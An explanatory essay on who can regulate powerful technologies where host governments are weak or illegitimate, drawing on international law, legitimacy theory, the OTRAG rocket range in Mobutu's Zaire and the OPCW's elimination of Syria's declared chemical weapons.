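# Who regulates powerful technologies where the government is weak, illegitimate or unaccountable

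## Who is supposed to regulate, and what legitimacy has to do with it

Governments normally regulate the technologies that people develop, house or use on their territory. This assumes that a government can enforce its decisions and has some right to make them. Both assumptions fail in many countries. Some governments control little beyond the capital. Others took power by force, or hold elections in which part of the population cannot vote. Who regulates is then an open question, and it matters most for transformative technologies, which can change how people live, fight or are governed on a large scale. Examples include advanced AI, long-range rockets and gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population.

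The host government is the authority in power where people develop, house or use a powerful technology. An external regulator is any body outside the host government that sets and enforces limits there. It may be a company's home state, where it has its legal seat or base, or a supplier state, whose firms provide parts or services the technology cannot easily do without. It may also be a UN organ, a neighbouring government or a private firm.

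### What regulating takes

Regulating a technology involves four jobs. Somebody has to write rules, such as who may launch a rocket and where its stages may fall. Somebody has to inspect operators, because their unchecked accounts of their own conduct are unreliable. Somebody has to punish violations with fines, prison or the loss of a licence. And people harmed by the technology need a body to complain to that must answer them. Handling complaints gets the least attention of the four, though complaints are often how a regulator learns that its rules are bad.

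Civil aviation shows that an outside body can do some of these jobs without being able to do the others. A working national authority writes safety standards, sends inspectors into hangars, grounds airlines that fail and takes reports from pilots. Some national authorities cannot do this, and since 2006 the European Union has kept a list of airlines that may not use its airports. For some countries, including the Democratic Republic of Congo, the list has covered every airline that the national authority licensed. The EU sets a rule and imposes a penalty, but it has no standing right to inspect hangars in Kinshasa, and a passenger on a domestic Congolese flight has nobody at the EU to complain to. Outsiders who control access to something valuable can often write rules and punish from a distance, but they have to enter the country to inspect, and they can't run a complaints procedure unless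 they are willing to answer to people who are not their own citizens.

### The legal default

International law leaves all four jobs to the territorial state. Article 2(1) of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, which means that each state, however small or badly run, makes the law for its own territory and no other state has authority there. Under Article 2(7), the UN may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state.

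That paragraph restrains the organisation. A parallel rule of non-intervention applies between states under customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, described the rule in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. A state breaks it by coercing another state over choices that state is entitled to make freely, such as its political and economic system. In the same judgment, the court declined to treat the American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach. Refusing to sell a technology abroad is therefore much safer legally than sending in inspectors uninvited. This helps to explain the appeal of export controls, laws that require permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge to certain countries, users or uses.

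Article 2(7) of the UN Charter has an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Once the Security Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may order measures that bind every member, from an embargo to the use of force. Such a decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council will rarely order such measures over a technology that endangers only the inhabitants of one country if that country's government has an ally among those five.

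Sovereignty also carries a duty towards other states. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. A state, the court said, may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Two further findings matter for weak governments. Control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there, and Britain violated Albanian sovereignty when its navy went back and swept the channel without permission. An injured state can therefore claim compensation but may not take over the regulator's work. Lawyers now generally read the duty as requiring reasonable effort with the means available, so a government with few means owes less.

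### Whose consent counts

A foreign agency may do much that the host government could do itself, including inspect and arrest, if that government consents. Who counts as the government therefore matters a great deal. *Recognition Rules* (Cole, Hachem and Hathaway, 2025) calls the consent of governments the cornerstone of international law and diplomacy, and lists recent disputes over who governs Venezuela, Libya, Yemen, Myanmar, Afghanistan and Niger.

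The usual answer is whoever has effective control of a territory, meaning the power to give orders there and enforce them. According to *Recognition, between Domestic and International Law* (Anderson 2025), states have largely accepted that a regime with such control over a state's people and land is entitled to be treated as its government. A classic authority is an arbitration over Costa Rica, where Federico Tinoco seized power in 1917 and fell in 1919. His successors annulled his contracts, and Britain, which had never recognised his government, brought claims for a bank and an oil company that had dealt with it. The sole arbitrator was William Taft, chief justice of the United States and a former president. He held in *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923) that Tinoco had run the country's actual government and could bind Costa Rica. Taft gave little weight to foreign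 refusals to recognise Tinoco, because they were based on how he had taken power rather than on whether he governed.

Recognition is one state's decision to treat a given authority as the government of another. Many states have stopped announcing such decisions and simply deal with whoever is in charge. *Identifying Governments in International Law* (Pavlopoulos, 2025) notes that practice is so inconsistent that some suggest there are no settled objective criteria. The African Union is stricter than most. Article 30 of its founding act excludes governments that took power by unconstitutional means from the Union's activities, as *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* (IACL-AIDC Blog) explains. Elsewhere, states have occasionally applied tests of democratic origin, but not consistently enough to make them law.

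In 1950, when two rival governments claimed to represent China, the UN tried and failed to agree on a test for deciding such disputes. Cuba proposed four criteria: effective authority over the territory, the general consent of the population, willingness to meet the state's international obligations, and respect for human rights. The United Kingdom thought control and obedience should be enough if they looked permanent. The Nationalist government in Taiwan, which then held China's seat, wanted popular consent shown through free or internationally observed elections. A sub-committee reduced the proposals to a short list of factors, and Egypt moved to delete the list. The committee's report, *Recognition by the United Nations of the Representation of a Member State* (1950), records 27 votes for deletion, 13 against and 14 abstentions. Britain and the Soviet Union voted for deletion, but the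 United States did not. That December, the General Assembly recommended considering rival claims in light of the Charter's purposes and principles and "the circumstances of each case". It added that its attitude on a seat would not by itself affect any member's direct relations with the state concerned.

In practice, the UN's nine-member Credentials Committee examines rival claims and postpones decisions on awkward ones. Myanmar is the current example. The military overthrew the elected government in February 2021 and claims authority because it controls territory and administration. The National Unity Government, formed by the ousted lawmakers, claims to be the lawful successor to the 2020 elections, according to JURIST's *Who Rules Myanmar?* (2026). Kyaw Moe Tun, the ambassador from before the coup, sided with the ousted government and kept his seat. The authorities in Naypyidaw say that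 they dismissed him in 2021 for failing to follow instructions and that his activities are illegal. In September 2026 they declared his status revoked, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026). On 2 December the committee again deferred its decision and he remained in the seat, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026).

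A statement by 191 civil society organisations, in Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), welcomes the deferral of the decision on Myanmar's UN seat as a public rejection of the military's bid for international legitimacy. That reads a lot into a postponement, which leaves the sitting envoy in place whatever the merits, as it did for Myanmar, Afghanistan and Libya in 2022, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022). Deferral also kept the envoy of the toppled Afghan government at the UN during the Taliban's first period in power, from 1996 to 2001, according to Dawn. The Taliban returned to power in 2021 and still had no seat five years later, according to Andisha's *A System Working* (2026). Holding a seat also does not give an envoy control over the country. Burma Campaign UK concedes that Myanmar's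 seat does not protect civilians from airstrikes, and although the envoy can speak in New York about a dangerous technology, the position carries no power to send an inspector to a laboratory in Naypyidaw.

### The objection from stolen goods

The philosophers Thomas Pogge and Leif Wenar think that the rule of effective control rewards theft. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Pogge argues that a gang that overpowers a warehouse's guards can sell the goods but cannot make the buyer their legal owner, whereas a gang that overpowers a government can legally transfer ownership of the country's oil. He calls this legal power the resource privilege, and pairs it with a borrowing privilege, the power to take on debts that the country must repay after the ruler has gone. Both privileges make seizing power more rewarding, so Pogge argues that the rule helps to cause coups as well as accepting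 the rulers they install.

In *Blood Oil* (2016), Wenar treats the point as one about property. The two main human rights covenants of 1966 provide that peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth. Wenar argues that a ruler can sell that wealth on the people's behalf only if the people can find out about the sales and object without grave danger, and that importing states should stop buying where they cannot. The argument extends fairly naturally from oil to what a technology company wants from a host government, such as land, a launch site or citizens' records.

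One reply concerns who would apply the test. If law gave a state's powers to its rightful rulers instead of its actual ones, an exiled government could lawfully invite a foreign army in. In *Whither Democratic Legitimism?*, the American lawyer Brad Roth connects acknowledging a government's status to permitting such force "by invitation", and tries to explain, from how the legal order works, why states never made a settled practice of judging governments by their legitimacy. Small states in particular have reason to fear a test that large ones would administer. Pogge recognizes this problem and proposes that an independent panel of jurists judge whether a government holds power constitutionally, though states would still have to agree to set up the panel and follow its judgments.

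People living under a ruler they did not choose still need vaccines and valid birth certificates. In its 1971 advisory opinion on South Africa's unlawful rule over Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that refusing to recognise a regime should not deprive the inhabitants of such things. Wenar's version would do less of this harm than a general refusal of recognition, because it covers only sales of resources. It would still leave the inhabitants poorer if the ban held, and would achieve little if other buyers stepped in.

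Existing law contains a small safeguard, as the Costa Rican case shows. Although Taft accepted Tinoco's government as real, Britain lost both claims. The bank had advanced money in the last weeks of a collapsing regime, with every reason to know that it was for Tinoco and his brother personally. The transactions were "full of irregularities", according to the digest reproduced by Probe International. The oil concession failed because it broke Tinoco's own constitution. People who knowingly deal with a ruler who is enriching himself therefore do so at their own risk, but that risk arises only once the ruler has fallen and a successor repudiates the deal, which may be decades later.

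### Three ways for a government to fall short

In the clearest case, no authority controls the territory. *Limited Statehood Does Not Equal Civil War* (Risse and Stollenwerk, 2018) points out that Somalia kept its international recognition for decades while its government had no meaningful control over most of the country. That government could make a foreign project lawful by signing an agreement, but it could not send anyone to inspect the project.

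Elsewhere an authority does control the territory but nobody chose it. A military regime may have competent engineers, working courts and a police force that people obey, and so be quite able to regulate. It will tend to regulate in its own interest, and complaining to it may be dangerous. (If the authority is a foreign army, the law of occupation adds duties of its own.)

A government may also be accountable to only some of the people it rules. Apartheid South Africa held regular elections but excluded the black majority from them, and it secretly built six nuclear weapons. Risse and Stollenwerk give the example of Nazi Germany, which had a full monopoly of force but provided no security to Jews, homosexuals and others. High state capacity makes things worse for excluded groups because they face an efficient state whose officials they cannot remove.

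A country can have several of these conditions at once. Myanmar's military holds the capital without having won a free election and has lost large areas to armed opponents. In November 2026, the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority. The conditions should still be distinguished because they call for different remedies. Money and training may help a government that is merely weak, but they may do harm if given to one that preys on part of its population.

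### Two senses of legitimacy

An authority has empirical legitimacy when the people under it regard its rule as rightful. It has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule by a moral or legal standard. A popular government that persecutes a minority may be widely accepted but have little right to rule. Conversely, people sometimes see a scrupulous foreign mission with a lawful mandate as an intruder.

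Any regulator benefits when people accept its authority. People obey a rule because it suits them, because they fear punishment, because they agree with it, or because they think whoever made it was entitled to. Schmelzle (2011) argues in *Evaluating Governance* that only the last reason produces stable compliance with unwelcome rules without costly enforcement. A regulator with few police therefore has a particular need for this belief. The belief is hard to measure where the government jails its critics, because people asked about that government have good reason to lie.

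There is no agreed test of normative legitimacy. The votes of 1950 suggest that diplomats have not produced one because they have interests to protect, but philosophers, who have no such interests, disagree too. On what Schmelzle calls an instrumental view, the capacity to govern effectively is enough to make a government legitimate. On an intrinsic view, some ways of ruling, such as democracy, are valuable whatever their results. A competent autocracy is therefore legitimate on the first view but not on the second, and evidence of how well it governs cannot settle which view is right. Most scholars accept that legitimacy means a moral right to rule, but they dispute what that right contains. Any body that applied a test would also need legitimacy itself, which is why standards for judging international institutions have become a separate subject. Narrower questions, such as who can vote,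 who can remove an official and who can sue, do have factual answers.

### When outsiders govern successfully

An area of limited statehood is a territory or policy field in which the state cannot enforce its decisions or lacks a monopoly on force. The Brazilian Amazon is a territorial example, and tax collection in Greece was an example in a policy field. Most countries have some degree of limited statehood (about 85 percent in 2007, according to Risse and Stollenwerk). These areas are seldom lawless, because companies, aid agencies, religious leaders and even rebel groups provide rules and services. *Governance Under Anarchy* (Börzel and Risse, 2021) draws on more than a decade of research across four regions and attributes the well-run cases to fair institutions suited to their purpose, governors whom people accept, and trust among citizens.

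*External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Krasner and Risse 2014) examines what outsiders can add. It argues that their efforts fail, however well funded and designed, unless national elites or the communities concerned accept them; whose acceptance matters depends on the task. The paper measures a task's complexity by the number of separate interventions it takes and the number of organizations that have to coordinate. With local acceptance, a simple task succeeds even under a loose arrangement, but a complex one also needs strong institutions, with precise rules, independent monitoring, adequate money and room to adapt.

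Health care in Somalia fits the pattern. Krasner and Risse write in a summary for Good Authority that outside agencies distributed bednets against malaria throughout the country, including its war zones. HIV treatment, which requires repeated contact with patients and cooperation among many organizations, worked only in Somaliland, a breakaway region with a more or less functioning administration. It could not succeed in Puntland and the southeast because important political figures and much of the population rejected any engagement with the disease.

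Consent seems to matter too. In the studies Krasner and Risse collected, missions that a host government agreed to did better than administrations that outsiders imposed. Some of that gap may reflect selection, since governments that invite help are probably easier to help. Krasner and Risse do not claim to have a complete and tested theory, and they guard against circular reasoning. If success produces acceptance, finding the two together does not show that acceptance came first.

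Their evidence also comes mostly from outsiders who brought something people wanted, whereas a regulator forbids things. Continuous inspection of a laboratory or a data centre looks like what they call a complex task, since it involves many visits and many agencies, and by their reasoning it should fail without local acceptance and strong institutions. Refusing to export a component is a single act by a single government, and it takes effect without the cooperation of anyone in the host country. Inspectors therefore probably need local acceptance much more than suppliers do.

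Good performance sometimes earns a regulator public acceptance, which then improves its performance. This happened in the Solomon Islands, where an Australian-led mission took over the police, courts and finances in 2003 at the government's request. Its early success raised public support, and that support kept local politicians to the agreement. Schmelzle shows that for this loop to work, people must believe that results can justify authority, share the regulator's goals, be able to see who produced the results, and generalise from one success to the whole institution. A foreign regulator can fail to meet any of these conditions. The East German secret police was very effective at intimidating the opposition, but that did not give it the right to do so. Krasner and Risse note that even benign success can backfire, since an outside administration that delivers services well may make its local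 successor look worse by comparison.

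## A private rocket company in Mobutu's Zaire

OTRAG was a West German company that tried to launch satellites far more cheaply than governments could. The engineer Lutz Kayser founded it in 1974, and within two years it had leased an enormous test range in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Mobutu Sese Seko had seized power there in 1965 and ruled through the only legal party. Because he effectively controlled the state, he could bind the country to agreements whether or not its people had chosen him.

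### The contract

The range covered about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, in the north-east of Shaba province. Most accounts give a term of 24 years, ending in 2000, but The Week's *How a German firm and African dictator tried to launch satellites* (2020) gives 2025. According to The Week, Mobutu wanted the prestige of a space programme and an advantage over hostile neighbours. OTRAG promised him a free reconnaissance satellite, and Kayser said Mobutu wanted to "see every mouse on both sides of his frontier".

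The terms are public because *Afrique-Asie*, a left-wing Paris magazine, printed the contract in August 1977. According to *African Deception* (1978), a long defence of OTRAG by the editor of the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, West German officials blamed East German intelligence for stealing it from Zaire's embassy in Bonn. Under the contract, the company could take any measures it thought necessary to exercise "full and complete power in the territory". It alone could discipline its staff and their families, who were exempt from Zairian law. The government had to remove anyone OTRAG did not want in the area, and close the airspace to all aircraft except its own and the company's. Nobody could make "observations" there without OTRAG's permission, which on its face let the company turn away inspectors, including Mobutu's own.

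Reports of the rent differ widely. A press release from the American magazine Penthouse, attached to the CIA's *Penthouse News Release on German Missile Range in Zaire* (1977), put it at $50 million a year. Reason replied that OTRAG owed 5 percent of its launch revenue, starting in 1980, and estimated this at about $6 million a year. An article in *Afrique-Asie*, translated in the US government's *Translations on Sub-Saharan Africa* (JPRS, 1979), quoted a clause that postponed the rent until after a first launch from the range. The rent would then fall due at the end of the year in which a customer had paid OTRAG in full, in foreign currency, but no customer ever paid for a launch from Zaire.

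About 40,000 people lived in the area, according to the magazine *Jeune Afrique*, translated in another issue of JPRS's *Translations on Sub-Saharan Africa* (1979). None of the published terms obliged OTRAG to consult, compensate or protect them. *Jeune Afrique* thought they would hardly notice when the company left, but it quoted none of them. *Reason* likened the power to remove residents to American utility companies' power to take land, but left out that American landowners get compensation and a hearing in court.

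### The rocket and why it worried other governments

Kayser wanted to replace a few large, expensive rocket engines with many small, cheap ones. His basic module was a stack of steel tubes 27 centimetres across, which held diesel oil and nitric acid in separate tanks, with an engine at the bottom. Compressed air pushed the liquids into the engine, so it needed no pumps. In early versions, motors from Volkswagen windscreen wipers opened the valves. Engineers could fasten together as many modules as a payload required, with the later stages nested inside the first, and steer the rocket by throttling the engines on one side. SpaceOps News' *OTRAG* (2014), which is sympathetic to Kayser, puts the manufacturing cost of an engine below $2,000. OTRAG planned a version for 1981 that could lift ten tonnes into low orbit.

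A rocket of that size could also carry a warhead a very long way. Penthouse alleged that OTRAG was a front for the West German government to test cruise missiles and intermediate-range ballistic missiles in Zaire. A 1954 treaty barred West Germany from making such weapons on its own soil but did not mention making them elsewhere. The article relied on anonymous officials. The director of the CIA responded by asking for work to "confirm or deny" the allegations, which suggests he did not already know whether they were true. Two Soviet satellites passed over the range in July 1977, and neither superpower ever published a picture of weapons there. There is therefore little evidence of a secret German missile programme.

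The rocket's design was a more reasonable worry. *Reason* argued that it would be useless as a weapon because crews had to fuel it just before launch, in view of reconnaissance satellites. That might reassure a superpower with such satellites, but it would have done less to reassure Angola or Zambia, which had none. Soviet Scud missiles burned a similar mixture of kerosene and nitric acid, and Iraq fired them at Iranian cities in the 1980s.

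Kayser also offered to launch reconnaissance satellites for any government that wanted one, including China's. At the time, a country without its own rockets had to ask Washington or Moscow for a launch. Reason magazine suspected that both wanted to keep it that way, and that France and West Germany wanted to protect Ariane, the European rocket they were paying for. The magazine had no documents to prove this, and its editor was advising a private spaceport project, but the governments could easily have had both commercial and military motives.

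The tests were modest. *Reason* reported that the first rocket, launched on 17 May 1977, reached 20 kilometres, while *Jeune Afrique* reported that it reached 10 before it began to tumble. A second reached about 30 kilometres on 20 May 1978. The third crashed within seconds on 5 June 1978, in front of Mobutu and a German television crew. OTRAG's lawyer later described all three as technical successes.

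### Who could have supervised the company

Mobutu's government had the legal authority to supervise OTRAG but had contracted most of it away, and it stood to gain if the rockets worked. Its hold on Shaba province was also weak. Rebels based in Angola invaded the province in 1977 and 1978, and Mobutu needed foreign troops to drive them out both times. He could still end the lease before its term ended, whatever the contract said, because OTRAG had no means of holding the range against him.

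The people living on the range had no power over either the government or the company. They could not vote Mobutu out, and the contract put the company's staff beyond the reach of Zairian courts. They could in theory have sued OTRAG in West Germany, but a farmer in Shaba would have needed a German lawyer and a lot of money.

West Germany's research ministry had given Kayser's earlier firm about 4 million marks to develop the concept and an engine, and OTRAG tested engines on a stand it rented from the state aerospace research station at Lampoldshausen. But the government told parliament in June 1978 that it had not known of the Zaire contract when the parties signed it in December 1975. *Jeune Afrique* reported that West German intelligence had known of OTRAG's dealings with Zaire since late 1975. Both statements could be true if the intelligence service did not pass on what it knew.

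### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

Under general international law, a state is not responsible for what its private companies do abroad unless it directs them or adopts their conduct as its own. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter. Article VI makes each party internationally responsible for its "national activities in outer space", including those of private firms, whose activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". The wording was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to limit space activity to governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies to take part.

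Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires the "appropriate" state to supervise private space activities, but the treaty does not define the term. West Germany, where OTRAG had its seat, was the obvious candidate, and it ratified the treaty in 1971. Zaire signed the treaty in 1967 but did not ratify it, so it had no duty under Article VI to supervise OTRAG. Zaire also would have had no claim under the treaty if a rocket had fallen on a Zairian village, because Article VII makes a launching state liable only for damage to other parties to the treaty and their people.

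As OTRAG's home state, West Germany should have supervised the company when Mobutu did not, but the treaty defined that duty loosely. It does not say where outer space begins. Many lawyers use 100 kilometres as a working boundary, and none of the rockets launched from Zaire came near it, so West Germany could have argued that OTRAG had not yet done anything in space. The treaty also lets each state decide how to authorise and supervise its companies, and West Germany had no law for licensing private launches.

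Hildegard Hamm-Brücher, minister of state at the foreign office, set out the government's position on 15 June 1978 in a written answer to Gansel, a Social Democratic member of parliament. *Völkerrechtliche Praxis der Bundesrepublik Deutschland im Jahre 1978* (1980), a survey of West German practice in international law, summarises her answer. The government had carefully examined the contract and found it compatible with the Outer Space Treaty and with the country's arms control commitments. Since 4 May 1978, it had also required a permit for exporting rockets or rocket parts, even for civilian use.

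The West German government could refuse a permit to prevent a disturbance of peaceful relations between peoples or serious harm to the country's foreign relations. Hamm-Brücher mentioned no grounds concerning the safety or rights of people near a launch site. The new rule did not stop the tests. OTRAG launched two rockets within five weeks of the change, presumably with equipment already in Zaire. Gansel could at least make a minister explain the policy, but people in Shaba could not vote for or against him.

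### How the Zaire agreement ended

Protests achieved little at first. Penthouse reported in December 1977 that the Soviet ambassador in Kinshasa had made a formal complaint, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, publicly condemned the range that month. Other governments were also paying attention. Dodis' *OTRAG*, an entry in the database of Swiss diplomatic documents, lists a September 1977 memo about envoys of several governments who visited Mobutu in Switzerland. The Swiss thought the rocket tests might explain the visits. Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, asked the CIA what OTRAG was doing. The agency sent its *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG* (1978) in reply, along with an "alleged copy" of the contract, which a Paris magazine had already published.

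Force did not stop OTRAG either. Angola feared that the company's rockets were aimed at its capital, and *Jeune Afrique* reported that Angola wanted the rebels who invaded Shaba in May 1978 to make OTRAG's installations a priority target. The rebels never captured them. The Observer, a London newspaper, claimed that East Germany was directing the invasion, apparently to stop the tests, but NZPA-Reuter's *Attack ‘aims to end rocket tests’*, a wire report of the claim, noted that the Observer gave no source. OTRAG carried out its second launch while French paratroopers were fighting the rebels elsewhere in the province.

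Governments ended OTRAG's work in Zaire through a bargain in which each wanted something else. Zaire and Angola were trying to make peace, and Angola insisted that OTRAG leave. Mobutu invited the Angolan president, Agostinho Neto, to see the site, and then proposed that Angolan officers visit. OTRAG's managers suggested putting the launch area under UN control. Neto rejected all three offers, according to *Afrique-Asie*. Outside inspectors might have told the neighbours what the company was building, but Angola wanted the range closed.

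West Germany wanted diplomatic relations with Angola and better ones with the Soviet bloc. During a trip to Africa in July 1978, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt hinted that his government was doing everything it could to stop the project. A spokesman for the West German foreign ministry later said, unofficially, that Schmidt had asked the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, to raise the matter with Mobutu. The spokesman called the end of the lease "a big load off our minds" because the affair had begun to poison relations with the East. SpaceOps News says that Schmidt also promised Mobutu another 100 million marks in development aid, but cites no document for the sum.

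*Jeune Afrique* dates the suspension of the tests to August 1978 and the decision to cancel the contract to December. Zaire announced the cancellation in late April 1979, after the ruling party's political bureau met in Mobutu's home village. A day earlier, OTRAG's lawyer had sent the magazine a denial of any cancellation.

Much of this story comes from French magazines rather than government files, and the magazines disagree about whether Paris or Bonn took the lead. They agree that Angola got rid of a rocket range in a neighbouring country, West Germany repaired its relations with the East, and Mobutu escaped a quarrel that had become more trouble than it was worth. The accounts of the bargaining do not mention the 40,000 people on the range.

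### Libya and the limits of home-state control

OTRAG then looked for another host. One of its managers had already said privately that he would leave Zaire the next day if any other country would have him. Iran and Brazil refused, but Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya, invited the company to a desert site about 600 kilometres south of Tripoli, where launches began in March 1981. Libya would let OTRAG work, but its site was less suitable for launching satellites. The site in Zaire was closer to the equator, where a rocket gets more help from the Earth's rotation, and was much better placed for the orbits that communications satellites use.

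Libya had joined the Outer Space Treaty in 1968, so the home state and the host state now both had duties under it. But outsiders learned less than they had in Zaire, where a television crew had filmed the launches. SpaceOps News writes that Kayser reported about 14 launches from Libya, which nobody could verify because the authorities kept the public out. Libyan soldiers were reportedly present. According to SpaceOps News, the Libyan military seized equipment worth $50 million in 1982 and went on launching rockets itself. Other accounts date the seizure several years later. Libya is not known to have fielded a long-range missile based on the design, but supervision by the home state should prevent a foreign army from taking over such equipment.

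West Germany's export rule, in force throughout, covered rockets and parts leaving the country, but engineers could still travel with what they knew. The state probably constrained OTRAG more effectively through its finances. A German tax court found that the company had no intention of making a profit, and its financing collapsed, probably because investors had counted on using its losses to reduce their taxes. SpaceOps News blames Schmidt for the case, again without evidence. OTRAG made its last launch from Sweden in 1983, and its shareholders dissolved it in 1986.

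West Germany, as OTRAG's home state, therefore filled part of the regulatory gap, though late and indirectly. It helped to end the Zaire lease about three years after the lease began, and the tax ruling helped to end the company. But the government in Bonn acted mainly when OTRAG damaged its foreign policy, and the work moved to a more secretive place because the range was closed without controls on the firm's staff and equipment.

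The refusals suggest that a developer can't always find a dictator to take it in. Brazil was also a military dictatorship, but it had a large nuclear agreement with West Germany to protect, and it turned OTRAG down around the time of a visit by Schmidt. A host's willingness seems to have depended partly on what it could lose by annoying the home state, and Gaddafi had decided that the rockets were worth the risk. In 1987 West Germany and six other industrial states created the Missile Technology Control Regime, which set common export limits for large rockets. This made it harder for a developer to replace one supplier with another, but it placed no duties on countries that offered a launch site.

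## Syria's chemical weapons and the international inspectors

Unlike the export limits of 1987, which bind states that sell rockets, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds states that hold chemical weapons. Members may not develop, make, keep or use them, and a member with a stockpile must declare it, open it to inspection and destroy it while inspectors watch. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a body in The Hague that its member states fund and direct. All members vote in a yearly conference, and 41 of them sit on an executive council that deals with violations.

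The Chemical Weapons Convention binds only the states that join it, and in the summer of 2013 Syria was one of the few that had not. It joined that autumn, and the OPCW became the regulator of a chemical arsenal held by a government fighting a civil war.

### How Syria came under the treaty

Bashar al-Assad inherited the presidency from his father, who took power in a coup in 1970. Syrians could not vote him out, because the referendums that confirmed him offered no other candidate. By 2013 his forces had lost large parts of the north and east, and more than a hundred governments had called an opposition coalition the legitimate representative of the Syrian people. But Assad's government still held Syria's seat at the UN and his army still had the chemical weapons, so anyone who wanted the weapons removed had to deal with him.

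On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs around Damascus. They reportedly killed more than 1,000 people, including hundreds of children (UN News, 2025). *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) estimates that 1,400 died. A UN team already in Damascus to investigate earlier reports of gas reached the suburbs within days. In September it confirmed that the rockets had contained sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired them. Syria and Russia blamed the rebels, while the United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government.

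President Obama had warned a year earlier that the use of chemical weapons would cross a red line, and he now prepared air strikes. But the British parliament voted against taking part, and Congress looked likely to do the same. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria give up the weapons instead, and Syria quickly agreed. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) attributes Syria's decision to Russian and American pressure and the wish to avert the strikes. Syria acceded to the convention on 14 September, the same day the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a disarmament plan in Geneva.

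The OPCW's executive council set a timetable for the plan on 27 September. Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and its whole arsenal by the middle of 2014, much faster than the convention normally requires. Inspectors could also visit any site that another member state linked to the programme, even if Syria had not declared it. Hours later, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which made the timetable binding and ordered Syria to give inspectors unrestricted access. The Council promised to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria disobeyed, but that would require another resolution, which Russia could veto.

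In Resolution 2118, the Security Council relied on Assad to hand over his chemical weapons while endorsing a plan for a transitional government with full executive powers, which would have removed him from office. Syria's consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention was also open to legal challenge, because a treaty is void if a state joins it under an unlawful threat of force, and the Council had not authorised the strikes that the United States was threatening. Assad's government never used this argument to leave the convention, and Russia had no reason to undo its own deal.

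### From declaration to destruction

Syria sent the OPCW a first list of its weapons in September and a formal declaration in October. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 1,230 empty munitions, and 41 facilities at 23 sites. Only about 20 tonnes were mustard agent ready for use. Most of the rest were precursors, the ingredients that Syrian crews would have mixed to make sarin and other nerve agents shortly before an attack.

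The first inspectors arrived on 1 October 2013. They checked the equipment and containers at each site against Syria's declaration, sealed what they had counted, and watched Syrian workers wreck the machinery with cutting torches and heavy vehicles. By the end of the month they had visited 21 of the 23 sites. The other two were too dangerous to reach, but Syrian staff filmed one of them for the inspectors with a sealed camera that recorded its position. On 31 October, a day before the deadline, the OPCW announced that Syria had disabled all its declared production and filling equipment.

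The OPCW had never worked in a war, so it formed a joint mission with the UN under the Dutch diplomat Sigrid Kaag. The OPCW checked the weapons, while the UN handled security, transport and contacts with the warring parties. Syrian soldiers packed the chemicals and drove them to the port of Latakia, through territory where rebels could attack the convoys. The mission did not guard or move the chemicals.

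Nobody could build and protect a destruction plant in Syria during the war, so the chemicals had to be shipped out. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, so the Security Council had to authorise an exception. The United States asked Albania, which had destroyed a small stockpile of its own, to take the most dangerous chemicals. Albanians protested and their prime minister refused. Syrians who lived beside the depots had never had a say over the chemicals stored near them. The United States then fitted out a cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*, to destroy these chemicals at sea.

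Danish and Norwegian ships collected the chemicals at Latakia, escorted by warships from several countries, including Russia and China. The first load left on 7 January 2014, a week after the deadline for the most dangerous chemicals. By early February, when everything should have been gone, only two small loads had left. Syria said the roads were unsafe and asked for more equipment. American officials accused it of stalling. The last load, about 8 percent of the total, left on 23 June.

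Crews on the *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes of mustard and sarin precursor by mixing them with water and other chemicals in heated reactors, finishing in August 2014. Commercial and state plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States disposed of the remaining chemicals and the waste. The last of the declared chemicals had been destroyed by January 2016.

Destroying the production facilities took longer. By August 2016 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of 24 of the 27 facilities that Syria had declared by then, and fighting kept people away from the other three. The OPCW has since confirmed the destruction of all 27, according to its monthly report to its executive council, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The operation succeeded in eliminating the declared programme.

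### What the declaration left out

The OPCW can count the weapons a government shows it, but a government that wants to keep some will not show it all of them. In 2014 it set up a team to check Syria's declaration. The team compared the declared quantities with production and purchase records, interviewed Syrian specialists and took samples. By early 2015 it had found traces of the nerve agents sarin and VX at a military research site where Syria had declared no such work.

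Syria responded to such findings by amending its declaration, 20 times in all according to UN News, but still did not satisfy the inspectors. Of the 26 problems that the OPCW had raised since 2014, Syria and the inspectors had settled seven by May 2026. The OPCW warned that the other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared.

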